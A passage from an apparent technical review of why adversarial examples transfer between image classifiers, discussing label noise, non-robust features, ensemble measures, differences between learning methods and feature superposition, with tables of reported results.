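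The rest must come from how the network fits the labels. As Sanyal and colleagues point out, a classifier could give the right answer everywhere except at the mislabelled training images. In the squares data, a test image and the nearest mislabelled image of the same colour almost always differ by about 0.19 in at least one pixel value, so such a classifier would resist changes almost as large as the theorem allows. With the ResNet-18, however, very small changes to almost any image could change the answer.

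Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, proved that a classifier that fits wrong labels must be vulnerable to adversarial examples whatever the data distribution, provided the training set is large enough. They roughly estimated that the theorem would require about 10^784 images for MNIST at a perturbation size of 0.2, yet experiments show a strong effect with 50,000. They also showed that the theorem can't be greatly improved without further assumptions, by constructing a distribution on which a robust classifier fits an exponentially large number of noisy examples. They concluded that the effect seen in practice must depend on the data distribution and on the biases of the model and its training.

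Sanyal and colleagues give an example in which robustness depends on the type of classifier. On one family of noisy data sets, the best classifier of one type does not fit the wrong labels and is both accurate and robust. A classifier of another type can fit every label and still be accurate on ordinary data, but its adversarial error is then at least 10 per cent.

Sanyal and colleagues also found wrong labels in two real image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10, by inspecting the training images that adversarially trained networks had misclassified. Removing the mislabelled images was not enough to make networks robust. In Paleka and Sanyal's experiments, human labelling mistakes did less harm than the same number of random ones, so the squares, with their random wrong labels, probably exaggerate how much mislabelling matters for photographs.

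The squares therefore show that a network can be vulnerable without fragile predictive features, but Nakkiran attacked a single network and did not test for transfer. Two networks trained on separate samples of squares would have different mislabelled images to fit, so they might be vulnerable in different directions. If attacks did transfer between them, neither shared examples nor predictive features could easily explain it, which would be good evidence for the geometric explanation.

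Engstrom and colleagues called the squares a neat demonstration that adversarial examples can come from overfitting. They also saw the experiment as support for their view that the data matter, since the networks were robust without wrong labels or overfitting.

### Whether the definition excludes anything

Nakkiran did not use the formal definition of a non-robust feature to describe the squares because he considers it "vacuous". He says every data distribution has non-robust features by that definition, so finding them reveals nothing about the data. For any robust feature, one can construct a non-robust one with the same value on every image the distribution can produce.

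In the squares example, let f be +1 for an image that is mostly white and −1 for one that is mostly black. Its correlation with the label is 0.8, because nine labels in ten agree with the colour. Let f′ equal f when all the pixel values lie within 0.1 of +1 or all lie within 0.1 of −1, and −f otherwise. The two functions are identical on the data. But almost every image has a pixel value very close to the edge of its range, and pushing that value past the edge by 0.001 reverses f′. Under attack, the correlation of f′ with the label falls from 0.8 to −1.

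So f′ is a useful, non-robust feature even though the data have no fragile pattern, because the definition allows a feature to be any function of the image. One could exclude f′ by counting only the features that a certain kind of network tends to learn. But then the list of non-robust features would depend on the architecture, making it harder to contrast features of the data with effects of the architecture.

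Engstrom and colleagues did not answer this objection directly. They replied that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing the bugs in networks would not eliminate adversarial examples. They came closer in their reply to Goh's objection about mixed features, where they conceded that the definition is looser than their experimental results. Ilyas and colleagues had made the same admission in the original paper and left a better definition to future work.

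Training on relabelled images does exclude f′. An attack on f′ moves one pixel of a white image just out of range, and the image is then labelled "black". A new network trained on such images would learn the colours the wrong way round and fail on ordinary squares. For practical purposes, then, a non-robust feature is something a new network can learn from shifted-label images and use on ordinary ones. This definition works for whole training sets, but it cannot be used to determine whether a particular adversarial example uses such a feature.

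### Measuring features with an ensemble

Crawford and colleagues proposed a measure for individual adversarial examples. For each network they attack, they train four more in the same way from different seeds, and average the class probabilities that the four assign to an image. They compare the averages for the original and adversarial images. They conclude that the attack has changed features of the data if the averages are very different, and call the example an adversarial bug if the averages are almost the same.

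Crawford and colleagues compare the averages using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and largest when the lists have no class in common. Confident networks produce larger distances, so they divide by the typical distance between two ordinary images, one from the original class and one from the class the attack produced. A value of 1 means that the four networks' answer changed as much as it would between, for example, a photograph of a cat and one of a dog.

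When the measure is near zero, the networks' probabilities have barely changed. Suppose the four networks' average for a cat picture moves from 95 per cent "cat" and 5 per cent "dog" to 90 and 10. If ordinary cats and dogs are typically 0.9 apart, the measure is about 0.09. It stays below 0.01 only if the probabilities move by less than about half a percentage point.

Crawford and colleagues used targeted PGD with 100 steps to attack ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10, and counted only the attacks that succeeded. They tested standard training and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights whose loss stays low even after the worst small change to them. The table gives each network's accuracy under attack and the share of successful attacks below each of two cut-offs.

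| Perturbation size | Standard: accuracy | Standard: below 0.01 | Standard: below 0.10 | SAM: accuracy | SAM: below 0.01 | SAM: below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 0.5% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 0.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

With standard training, the share of adversarial bugs falls from 23.1 per cent at an attack size of 1/255 to zero at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues conclude that weak attacks often use bugs and that stronger ones mostly manipulate non-robust features. Adversarially trained networks show the same pattern at larger attack sizes, where 9.0 per cent of examples are below 0.01 at 8/255 and 0.7 per cent at 32/255.

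The percentages depend heavily on the cut-off, especially for the other data set, SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. At 3/255, only 0.4 per cent of the successful attacks on SVHN were below 0.01, but 34.7 per cent were below 0.10. The trend is therefore safer to rely on than any single percentage.

The trend could appear even if attacks do not switch from bugs to features as they grow. In the linear example with independent seeds, the attack direction is the same at every size, and a tenth of its effect carries over to a new model. An attack of length 0.35 flips the attacked model's prediction but lowers a new model's score only from 1 to 0.89. At length 3.5, the attack flips the new model's prediction too. The ensemble measure would therefore rise from nearly zero to a high value with the same mixture of shared and private directions.

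Values above the cut-offs do not imply transfer either. At a perturbation size of 8/255, almost none of Crawford and colleagues' PGD examples had values below 0.10, but nearly half of Nakkiran's PGD examples at the same size failed to make a new network predict the target class. The networks and attacks were different, but both results can be true because an attack can shift another network's probabilities without changing its answer. Crawford and colleagues suggest that bugs and features are probably the ends of a continuous range.

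### Augmentation and sharpness

Two other results support the distinction between bugs and features without relying on transfer alone. Crawford and colleagues used networks trained on randomly altered images, so the features these networks use should survive such changes. The researchers made two sets of targeted adversarial examples at 16/255, one with ordinary PGD and one with Nakkiran's method, and applied the same random changes to both.

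The attacked network still gave the target label to 95.1 per cent of the ordinary PGD examples but to only 3.9 per cent of the non-transferring ones, and it classified 85.7 per cent of the non-transferring ones correctly again. The non-transferring examples are therefore more fragile than ordinary photographs or ordinary adversarial examples. Plots of the loss around individual examples are consistent with this. The loss rose steeply in every direction around a non-transferring example but was about as flat around a feature-based example as around an ordinary photograph.

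SAM is a good way to test whether this steepness matters. At 1/255, it cut the share of successful attacks below 0.01 from 23.1 to 0.5 per cent and raised accuracy under attack by more than 12 points. Other researchers had suggested that SAM helps because it makes networks learn more robust features. To test that idea, Crawford and colleagues built perturbations using only the gradients of the four other networks and looked for the smallest one that fooled the target network. The average L2 length was 0.38 for both standard training and SAM, compared with 1.61 for adversarial training.

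SAM therefore seems to remove bugs and leave the features about as fragile as before, much like weight decay in the linear example. However, the four comparison networks were also trained with SAM. If SAM makes networks trained from different seeds more alike, the same perturbation will move the comparison networks further, and the share of bugs will fall partly for that reason.

### Transfer between seeds of one architecture

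The ensemble measure treats transfer between seeds as a sign that an attack uses features of the data. This assumes an answer to the question in dispute, so the measure cannot settle it. All five networks have the same architecture and training procedure. If the architecture gave every seed the same useless sensitivity, an attack on that sensitivity would fool all five networks, and the measure would count the sensitivity as a feature of the data.

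Crawford and colleagues justify their assumption by citing evidence that networks trained from different seeds, especially convolutional networks, reach very similar decision boundaries. But the shared-feature and geometric explanations both try to account for this agreement. If anything, the especially strong agreement among convolutional networks is a reason to suspect that architecture contributes to it. The paper warns that the assumption may fail for some architectures and data sets, but it means cases where training runs differ a lot, not cases where they agree for the wrong reason.

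Nakkiran's construction has the same limitation. In the linear example where the architecture gives the leftover parts a cosine of 0.5, each model's squared length of 10 consists of 1 from the data, 4.5 from a leftover part that every seed shares and 4.5 from a part private to that seed. The cosine between two models is 0.55, of which the data supply only 0.1. The ten extra networks cancel both shared parts, so the attack again uses only the private part and fails to transfer, even though most of the ordinary transfer came from the architecture.

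Relabelled training can separate the cases that transfer cannot, as the table shows.

| What the perturbation changes | Transfers between seeds | Counts as a feature in the ensemble measure | Teaches a new network about ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| A predictive pattern that every seed learns | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A useless sensitivity that the architecture gives every seed | Yes | Yes | No |
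| A quirk of one trained network | No | No | No |

Accuracy drops to near chance after training on non-transferring images. This shows that the part of the perturbation that all seeds respond to includes something predictive, but not that all of it is predictive. Nakkiran's attack removes predictive patterns along with useless ones that all seeds are sensitive to, so transfer and learning would both fail whatever the proportion of each.

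Engstrom and colleagues argued that this joint collapse strengthens the connection between transfer and predictive features. It rules out the possibility that new networks learn from perturbations through something unrelated to what networks trained from different seeds have in common. But the same collapse would occur whether predictive features accounted for most of the transfer or only a small part of it.

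The augmentation test doesn't rule out a useless sensitivity shared by the networks. Convolutional networks apply the same filters across the whole image, so a useless sensitivity caused by this design might survive cropping and shifting as well as a real feature does. The test also compared only ordinary PGD examples with examples built not to transfer, and a shared useless sensitivity would be present in the ordinary examples and absent from the others.

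A more informative experiment would look for perturbations that fool new ResNets but not networks of other architectures, such as VGG, and then train networks on the perturbed images with random and shifted labels. If these networks learned little about ordinary images, much of the transfer between ResNets would come from their design. If they learned a good deal, ResNets would be using predictive patterns that the other architectures miss. Neither Nakkiran nor Crawford and colleagues tried this. The closest existing evidence is that several architectures learned from a ResNet-50's adversarial images in the original experiment, so at least some of the information in those images is not specific to ResNets.

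## Different learners that use different signals in the same data

Nearly all the networks compared so far learned to predict labels, and most of them could have learned the same patterns from their images. Under the shared-feature explanation, a learner that cannot use a pattern, or gains nothing from it, should not become vulnerable through it, so two models trained on identical images could have different adversarial directions. Two studies tested this by keeping the data fixed and changing the learner.

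### Why linear and quadratic models usually agree

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) trained linear and quadratic classifiers to tell threes from sevens in MNIST. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Their quadratic classifier does the same with every product of two pixel values, including each pixel's square. Both classified more than 98 per cent of the digits correctly.

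The attack changed each input by a single step of L2 length 4 along the input gradient, a root-mean-square change of about 0.14 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. More than 60 per cent of the examples transferred between the two models.

To find out why, Tramèr and colleagues used an attack that requires no model. They shifted every digit by a distance of 4 along the difference between the average three and the average seven, towards the other class. Faint traces of the other digit appeared in some images, but a person could still read them easily. The table shows how four types of classifier performed on the shifted images.

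| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

They explain this with a theorem that treats every classifier as a fixed mapping from images to features, followed by a linear classifier on those features. The features are pixels for the linear model, products of pixels for the quadratic model, and last-hidden-layer activations for a network. Let δ be half the difference between the two classes' average features, and Δ the cosine between δ and the weights of the final linear classifier. If Δ is positive, moving an image's features far enough along δ, towards the other class, changes the classifier's prediction.

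An attacker can change only the pixels, so the question is whether a shift in the pixels also moves the features along δ. The change in the features is α times δ plus β times a vector of the same length at right angles to δ. The theorem says that the shifted images will fool the classifier at least some of the time if Δ is much larger than its error rate and

average of (−yα) ≥ 1 + ((1 − Δ)/Δ) × average of |β|

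where y is the label, +1 or −1. For the quadratic model Δ was 0.51, so sideways movement counts almost in full (a factor of 0.96). The linear model, the quadratic model and the fully connected network all met the condition. The convolutional network, which lost the least accuracy, did not.

On this task, every accurate linear or quadratic model had a clearly positive Δ. Any two accurate models of these kinds must therefore be vulnerable to the same perturbation, whatever their training procedure or starting weights. The perturbation follows the difference between the class averages, so its direction also predicts the label, as the shared-feature explanation requires.

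The same attack worked on classifiers that sort Android apps from the DREBIN dataset into malware and harmless software. Changing an average of fewer than 10 of each app's 1,000 yes-or-no features reduced accuracy from above 94 per cent to 65 per cent for a linear model and 72 per cent for a neural network.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between the decision boundaries of different kinds of model on MNIST. Moving from a test image towards the nearest image of another class, they reached the boundary of a logistic regression model after about 4 units. Along the same direction, the boundaries of a support vector machine and a neural network were less than 1 unit from that point.

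The networks shared more than one adversarial direction, but how many they shared depended on the architecture. On average, 44 mutually orthogonal perturbations fooled a small fully connected network, and 25 of these also fooled a deeper one. For a pair of convolutional networks, 15 fooled the first and 2 of these also fooled the second.

### A pattern that a linear model cannot use

Tramèr and colleagues then changed the digits so that the two kinds of model would no longer need the same information. They allowed negative pixel values, set the signs of two centre pixels according to the class, and left the rest of each digit unchanged.

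| Digit | First centre pixel | Second centre pixel | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | + | + | + |
| 7 | − | − | + |
| 3 | + | − | − |
| 3 | − | + | − |

The product of the two pixels predicts the class perfectly. A quadratic classifier can use it through a single weight, but a linear classifier cannot use it. Suppose the pixel values a and b are always +1 or −1, the linear score is w₁a + w₂b + c, and sevens must score above zero and threes below. Adding the scores of the two kinds of seven cancels the pixel terms and leaves 2c, so c must be positive. The same sum for the two kinds of three is also 2c, so c must be negative. No weights satisfy both conditions.

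If the four arrangements are equally common within their classes, each centre pixel also averages zero for threes and for sevens. A linear model therefore gains nothing by giving these pixels any weight, and still has to tell the digits apart by their strokes.

After this change, both models were still vulnerable to small perturbations, but to different ones. An ordinary gradient step fooled the linear model, and changing the signs of the centre pixels fooled the quadratic one. Neither perturbation transferred to the other model, and fooling both at once required combining the two. Tramèr and colleagues do not give a transfer rate for the altered digits, so the result cannot be compared exactly with the earlier 60 per cent.

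They describe the attack on the quadratic model as flipping the signs of the two centre pixels. Flipping both would leave their product unchanged, so the attack presumably flips only one. If the pixels have values of ±1, moving one just past zero takes a perturbation just over 1 in length, about a quarter of the length used on the ordinary digits.

The theorem explains why transfer stopped. Once the product of the centre pixels separates the classes, the quadratic model can be accurate without relying on the strokes. A shift towards the average of the other class doesn't change the centre pixels, so their product stays the same.

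Suppose the quadratic model's gradient has length 3 along the centre pixels and length 1 along the linear model's own direction. The cosine between the two models' gradients is then 1/√10, or about 0.32. In the earlier linear example, each model's private sensitivity came from leftover initial weights, which predict nothing. Here the private part comes from a signal in the centre pixels that predicts the label perfectly. Low alignment between two models is therefore not evidence that either model's adversarial directions are useless.

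The result of training on relabelled images would also depend on the learner. If one centre pixel of a 3 is flipped and the image is labelled "7", the product of the centre pixels matches the label but the strokes do not. A new quadratic model that relied on the product would learn the right rule from such images. A new linear model could only learn to match strokes to the wrong digits, and would then classify only about 2 per cent of ordinary digits correctly. Tramèr and colleagues did not run this test, but these results follow from how they built the data.

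Training on the same data therefore does not guarantee shared adversarial directions, because the model family determines which signals a model can use. The quadratic model's extra sensitivity comes from a pattern in the data, so architecture matters here in a different way than the geometric explanation proposes. The example is artificial because Tramèr and colleagues planted a perfect predictor that one of the two models could not represent, whereas most deep networks can learn products of pixels. They left open whether any real data set has a similar property.

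### Four ways of learning from the same photographs

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, looked for such differences in real photographs. They compared supervised learning, in which a network learns to predict labels, with three self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels:

- Contrastive learning (SimCLR) trains a network to give similar outputs for two randomly altered versions of the same image, and different outputs for different images.
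- Masked image modelling (MAE) hides patches of an image and trains a network to fill them in from the rest.
- Diffusion modelling (DDPM) adds random noise to images and trains a network to remove it.

These methods produce an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, rather than a classifier. To measure what an encoder had learned, Li and colleagues fixed its weights and used labels to train a linear classifier on its outputs.

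They built a robust and a non-robust version of CIFAR-10 and of Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. As Ilyas and colleagues had done for their robust images, they adjusted unrelated images to match labelled training images in a network's last hidden layer. They used a standard network for the non-robust images and an adversarially trained one for the robust images. The table lists relative usefulness, which is a method's accuracy after training on each version divided by its accuracy after training on the original images.

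| Training images | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust | 0.880 | 0.791 | 0.896 | 0.831 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust | 0.914 | 0.433 | 0.307 | 0.512 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, robust | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.691 | 0.861 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust | 0.645 | 0.074 | 0.134 | 0.141 |

The non-robust images were slightly better than the robust ones for supervised learning on CIFAR-10, but much worse for every self-supervised method, especially on Tiny-ImageNet.

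A ratio of 0.433 still reflects some learning. In another test, Li and colleagues report 78.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 before any attack on the contrastive objective. If the baseline here is the same, 0.433 corresponds to about 34 per cent accuracy, more than three times chance. The lowest CIFAR-10 ratio, 0.307 for masked modelling, is also above chance if the baseline exceeds 33 per cent.

The non-robust images in this table all came from a supervised network, which might have favoured supervised learners. So Li and colleagues also made non-robust images by attacking encoders trained with each self-supervised method, using that method's own objective. They then trained all four methods on each set. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy when the attack started from photographs. Chance is 10 per cent.

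| Method used to make the images | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 22.2% | 41.8% | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Masked | 14.1% | 9.3% | 32.8% | 21.8% |
| Diffusion | 12.5% | 9.9% | 18.3% | 39.4% |

Each set of images worked best for the method that produced it, with some overlap. A supervised network trained on the contrastive images scored 22 per cent, and masked and diffusion models learned a little from each other's images. The pattern was less clear when the attack started from random noise. The contrastive learner then scored 21.7 per cent when trained on images made with the masked model, almost as much as a masked model trained on them (22.2 per cent).

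### Attacks between kinds of learning

Based on these results, Li and colleagues expected adversarial examples to transfer poorly between methods. To test this, they attacked encoders from all four methods through their linear classifiers, using the same classification loss for every attack. The supervised networks had three architectures (ResNet, DenseNet and Inception). Attacks transferred well among these three, but poorly between supervised and self-supervised networks and among the self-supervised ones.

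The paper shows these results as a grid of colours without printing the transfer rates, so the size of the gap is hard to judge. Li and colleagues conclude that the kind of learning matters much more than the architecture. If a common architecture were enough to produce common sensitivities, adversarial examples should have transferred more often between the contrastive and supervised ResNets than they did between a supervised ResNet and a supervised DenseNet.

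The comparison doesn't isolate the learning method, though, because the masked and diffusion models also differed from the supervised networks in architecture. The masked model was a transformer, and the diffusion model was a U-Net, which shrinks an image and then enlarges it again. The contrastive encoder was a ResNet. According to the main text, it and the supervised network were both ResNet-50s, but the list of training settings gives a ResNet-18 for contrastive learning.

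There was also only one network for each self-supervised method, so the experiment could not measure how well attacks transfer between two contrastive encoders trained from different seeds. It could measure transfer within supervised learning because it had three supervised networks. If attacks transfer poorly between contrastive encoders too, contrastive training may just leave each network with more quirks of its own.

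The contrastive encoder might keep more of its random starting sensitivities than the supervised networks do, which would reduce transfer even if both had learned the same features. Li and colleagues trained the supervised networks for 50 epochs with a weight decay of 0.0005, and the contrastive encoder for 2,000 epochs with a weight decay of 0.00001 and a starting step size a thousand times smaller. Under the simple rule for weight decay given earlier, the supervised settings would shrink leftover initial weights by about 40 per cent, and the contrastive settings by about one part in 10,000. Real optimisers and networks do not follow this rule exactly.

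A separate test shows that the choice of attack objective also matters. Li and colleagues made CIFAR-10 adversarial examples with an L-infinity limit of 4/255 by attacking different versions of the contrastive objective, then measured classification accuracy on those examples.

| Attack objective | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 78.5% |
| Contrastive loss as used in training | 70.3% |
| Contrastive loss without the extra output layers or random image changes | 59.8% |
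| Moving the encoder's output away from its original value | 33.2% |
| Classification loss | 0.8% |

The contrastive loss can rise without the class changing, because the learner has to match each image with itself and makes a mistake if it confuses one photograph of a cat with another. Simplifying the attack removed much of the gap. Li and colleagues concede that the difference between kinds of learning is not absolute and that attacks transfer better as the objectives become more alike.

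### Whether non-robust features are shortcuts

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts", patterns that help one kind of learning but are of little use to others. They count a feature as useful only if it works for every kind of learning, and score it by the method for which it works worst. They compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone adds to training images so that a network will associate it with a class.

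This standard is very strict, because adding another learner to the comparison can only lower a feature's score. Under it, the product of the centre pixels in the altered digits would count as a shortcut because a linear model can't use it, even though the product predicts the class perfectly.

The backdoor comparison also fails for clean photographs. A mark added only to the training images does not help a network classify clean photographs, but networks trained on the shifted-label set classified them far better than chance. The patterns those networks learned must therefore be present in clean photographs too.

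A defender of the shared-feature explanation could reply that a signal can be useful for predicting labels but not for reconstructing or matching images. Ilyas and colleagues defined usefulness as correlation with the label, so their claim does not imply that a network that fills in missing patches would learn the same signals.

By a rough calculation, a network trained to reconstruct images gains little from representing small perturbations. If CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the total squared variation in an image is about 3,072 × 0.0625 = 192. The perturbations in the non-robust images have an L2 length of at most 0.5, so their squared length is at most 0.25, less than 1/750 of that total. A network that minimises squared error could ignore them with almost no increase in its error. A supervised network has to use them, because the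 visible object in a non-robust image has no systematic connection with the label.

The self-supervised encoders probably learned about the visible objects instead of the perturbations. Li and colleagues trained the linear classifier on the same altered images, so it had to recover the labels from outputs that mostly described objects unrelated to those labels. The low scores show that the perturbations were hard to read from the encoders' outputs, but they are weak evidence about whether the perturbations carry information about the class.

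The robust images are a poor comparison because Li and colleagues limited changes to the non-robust images to a length of 0.5 but set no limit for the robust ones. A robust image can therefore change until it visibly resembles the object its label names, and any method that learns about visible objects will do well on it.

Li and colleagues' findings are still relevant despite the reply. In the transfer tests, all the encoders did the same task, classifying photographs with a linear classifier trained on labels. They were also all fragile. After training on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, accuracy at a perturbation size of 4/255 was 0.2 per cent for the contrastive encoder, 2.3 per cent for the masked one and 3.4 per cent for the diffusion model. If their weaknesses differ from those of supervised networks, having the same images and final task is not enough to make networks share adversarial directions.

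The results therefore limit the shared-feature explanation to models whose training rewards similar signals. Within supervised learning, they mostly support it. Attacks on supervised networks transferred between three different architectures, which fits the idea that predicting labels leads the networks to the same patterns. The stronger claim that non-robust features are not real depends on a particular definition of "real", but the shared-feature explanation does not.

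Learners trained on robust images also differed in how well they resisted attack. In a later version of the paper, a supervised network trained on these images had 12.4 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 when training included random flips and crops, and 4.3 per cent when it did not. Self-supervised encoders trained on them stayed below 3 per cent. Li and colleagues infer that the data alone may not account for adversarial vulnerability.

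### Later evidence on objectives and representations

Other work suggests that supervised and contrastive learning differ only partly. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) alters training images so that networks trained on them do badly on ordinary images. A single set of alterations can harm both kinds of learning, but the most effective version of the attack is different for each. One variant reduced the accuracy of supervised networks to between 9 and 12 per cent on four architectures, while another left them at 28 to 44 per cent but did more damage to contrastive learning. Changing the architecture did not change which variant was more damaging to each kind of learning.

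The objective also affects how much non-robust features matter relative to robust ones. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) found that a modified form of contrastive training strengthened an encoder's robust features without significantly affecting its non-robust ones. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports that encoders pretrained on ImageNet with MoCoV3, a contrastive method, consistently lost less accuracy under attack than encoders pretrained on it in other ways. These accuracy losses measure how vulnerable each encoder is, but testing for shared directions would also require trying attacks made on one encoder against another.

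Some researchers expect models trained with different objectives to become more alike as they improve. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that recent large models are converging on a common representation of the world, whatever their objectives and types of data. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) points out that, if so, adversarial examples should transfer more often, but leaves testing this to future research.

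*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that the measured similarity between two models' representations can change with the images used to compare them. Researchers usually measure this similarity by checking whether both models represent the same pairs of images as similar. The training objective was a crucial factor in how consistent the results were across data sets, with self-supervised vision models giving more consistent results than image classifiers or models trained on images with text. Evidence of convergence from one collection of images may therefore not hold for another. The study compares representations of ordinary images, and two models could agree on those while responding differently to small perturbations.

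*On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) uses similar representations to explain both transfer and the higher gradient alignment between similar architectures. It argues that two models well trained on the same data represent the same input distribution, even if their weights differ, and that two with the same architecture tend to learn similar representations. The altered digits contradict any version of this claim that ignores the model family.

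Even networks with the same architecture, data and objective may share less internally than this account suggests. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 to about 95 per cent accuracy and attacked them with universal perturbations, which apply the same pattern to every input. Pixel perturbations fooled other ResNet-18s about as often as the network they were made for, or slightly less often. Perturbations of a network's internal activations worked on that network but had little or no effect on the others, though attacks on the first layer transferred best.

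Reordering a network's hidden neurons, along with the weights that connect them, doesn't change its outputs. Two networks can therefore respond to the same pattern in an image but represent it along different internal directions. A change to one network's activations would then not have the same effect if applied to the other's. Both networks take the same pixels as input, so a perturbation of the image can alter the pattern for both.

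## Networks that pack overlapping features into few dimensions

Whether attacks transfer between two networks may depend on the angles between the internal directions of each network. These angles matter most when a layer must store more features than it has dimensions. For example, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet computes scores for 1,000 classes from a layer of 512 numbers. At most 512 directions can be at right angles to one another, so some of the 1,000 class directions must overlap.

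Researchers call this kind of packing "superposition". In this literature, a feature is any property that a network represents as a direction in one of its layers, whether or not it predicts a label. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) suggested that superposition might help explain adversarial examples, and that these examples might transfer between networks if correlations in the data determine which features overlap. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested both ideas in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*.

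### Interference

Suppose a layer stores each feature i along a direction vᵢ of length 1, with strength aᵢ. The layer's activations h are the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. The next layer can read feature j by taking the inner product of h with vⱼ, which gives

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i other than j

The first term is the feature's own strength, and the sum is interference from the other features. If two directions have an inner product of 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees), raising one feature by 1 raises the other's readout by 0.5.

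A layer with two dimensions could store three features, A, B and C, as unit vectors at angles of 0, 60 and 120 degrees. The inner product is 0.5 between A and B, 0.5 between B and C, and −0.5 between A and C. An input that contains only A has readouts (inner products with A, B and C) of 1, 0.5 and −0.5, so A's is still the largest. But if an input contains A and C, each at strength 1, the readouts are 0.5, 1 and 0.5. An input that contains only B has the same readouts, so the next layer produces the same output for both.

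Such mistakes are rare on ordinary data if the features are sparse, that is, if each is absent from most inputs. But an attacker can choose combinations of features that ordinary data seldom contain. Small overlaps are enough if there are many of them. If a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others, a perturbation of length 1 can raise each of those by 0.1, which raises the feature's readout by 1, as much as raising the feature itself by 1.

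### A task with a known right answer

Stevinson and colleagues built a task in which they could compute the correct label of any input, even one altered by an attack. Each input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, most of them zero, divided into one block per class. The numbers in a block are evidence for that class, and the label is the class whose block has the largest total. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer without changing the true label.

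Each network is linear. An encoder matrix Wₑ turns the input into m numbers, and a decoder scores each of k classes by taking the inner product of these numbers with that class's vector w_c. Because m is smaller than k, the class vectors have to overlap. The networks still classified more than 95 per cent of inputs correctly.

The best attack on such a network has a simple form. Among all perturbations δ of a given length, the one that most raises the score of a target class t relative to a source class s is proportional to

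Wₑᵀ (w_t − w_s)

where Wₑᵀ is the transpose of the encoder. To prove this, note that δ changes the m numbers by Wₑδ, and so changes the difference between the two scores by

(w_t − w_s) · Wₑδ = δ · Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a vector δ of a given length has the largest inner product with a fixed vector when the two point in the same direction.

In the trained networks, the encoder stored the evidence for each class c along nearly the same direction as the decoder's vector for that class, w_c. The attack therefore changes the evidence for every class roughly in proportion to w_c · (w_t − w_s), including classes other than the source s and the target t.

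Suppose the classes are A, B and C from the earlier example, and each has one input number that gives the evidence for it. To make the network classify the input (1, 0, 0) as B, the best perturbation is proportional to (−0.5, 0.5, 1), which changes the evidence for C the most. Adding 0.4 times this vector gives the input (0.8, 0.2, 0.4), with scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.1. The network classifies this input as B, although A still has the most evidence and B has the least. With three dimensions, the class vectors could be at right angles and the scores would equal the inputs. An attacker could then get the input classified as B only by giving B the most evidence, which would change the true label.

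Stevinson and colleagues compared this prediction with the perturbations that PGD found under an L2 limit of 0.2. The mean cosine between the two was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30, while random directions averaged zero. Adding a nonlinear step to the decoder hardly changed the result. Perturbations from attacks that do not compute gradients also resembled the prediction, but less closely. For 90 classes, the cosine was 0.79 for an attack that estimates the gradient from small trial changes and 0.55 for one based on random search.

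These cosines are weaker evidence for superposition than they look, because the proposition gives the gradient of a linear network whether or not the class vectors overlap. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the formula alone does not establish that superposition causes the vulnerability.

Experiments that changed the amount of overlap are more informative. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned class vectors at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With two dimensions, raising the number of classes from two to eight reduced accuracy under attack from 98.7 to 11.1 per cent. With five dimensions, going from 5 to 20 classes reduced it from 92.0 to 33.5 per cent. The task itself may explain part of this drop, because with more classes the second-highest class score is probably closer to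 the highest. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class vector to stay at right angles to all the others, attacks between the other classes left that class's inputs unchanged.

### The same features in different arrangements

Two networks can learn the same features and still be vulnerable to different attacks. Suppose a second network stores A, B and C in two dimensions but places A between the other two, so that A overlaps with both by 0.5 and the inner product of B and C is −0.5. This network also classifies every input with a single feature correctly. On the attacked input (0.8, 0.2, 0.4), its scores are 1.1, 0.4 and 0.7, so it correctly chooses A. Increasing C shifts the original network towards B but shifts this one towards A. The cosine between their best attacks from A to B is −0.33.

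Stevinson and colleagues prove that two networks have identical best attacks if rotating one network's encoder and class vectors together gives the other's, because a rotation leaves every inner product unchanged. Networks can therefore share adversarial directions even if none of their individual weights match.

To find out what makes arrangements agree, Stevinson and colleagues varied the correlations in the training inputs in three ways:

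- In the independent condition, each input number was zero or not regardless of the others.
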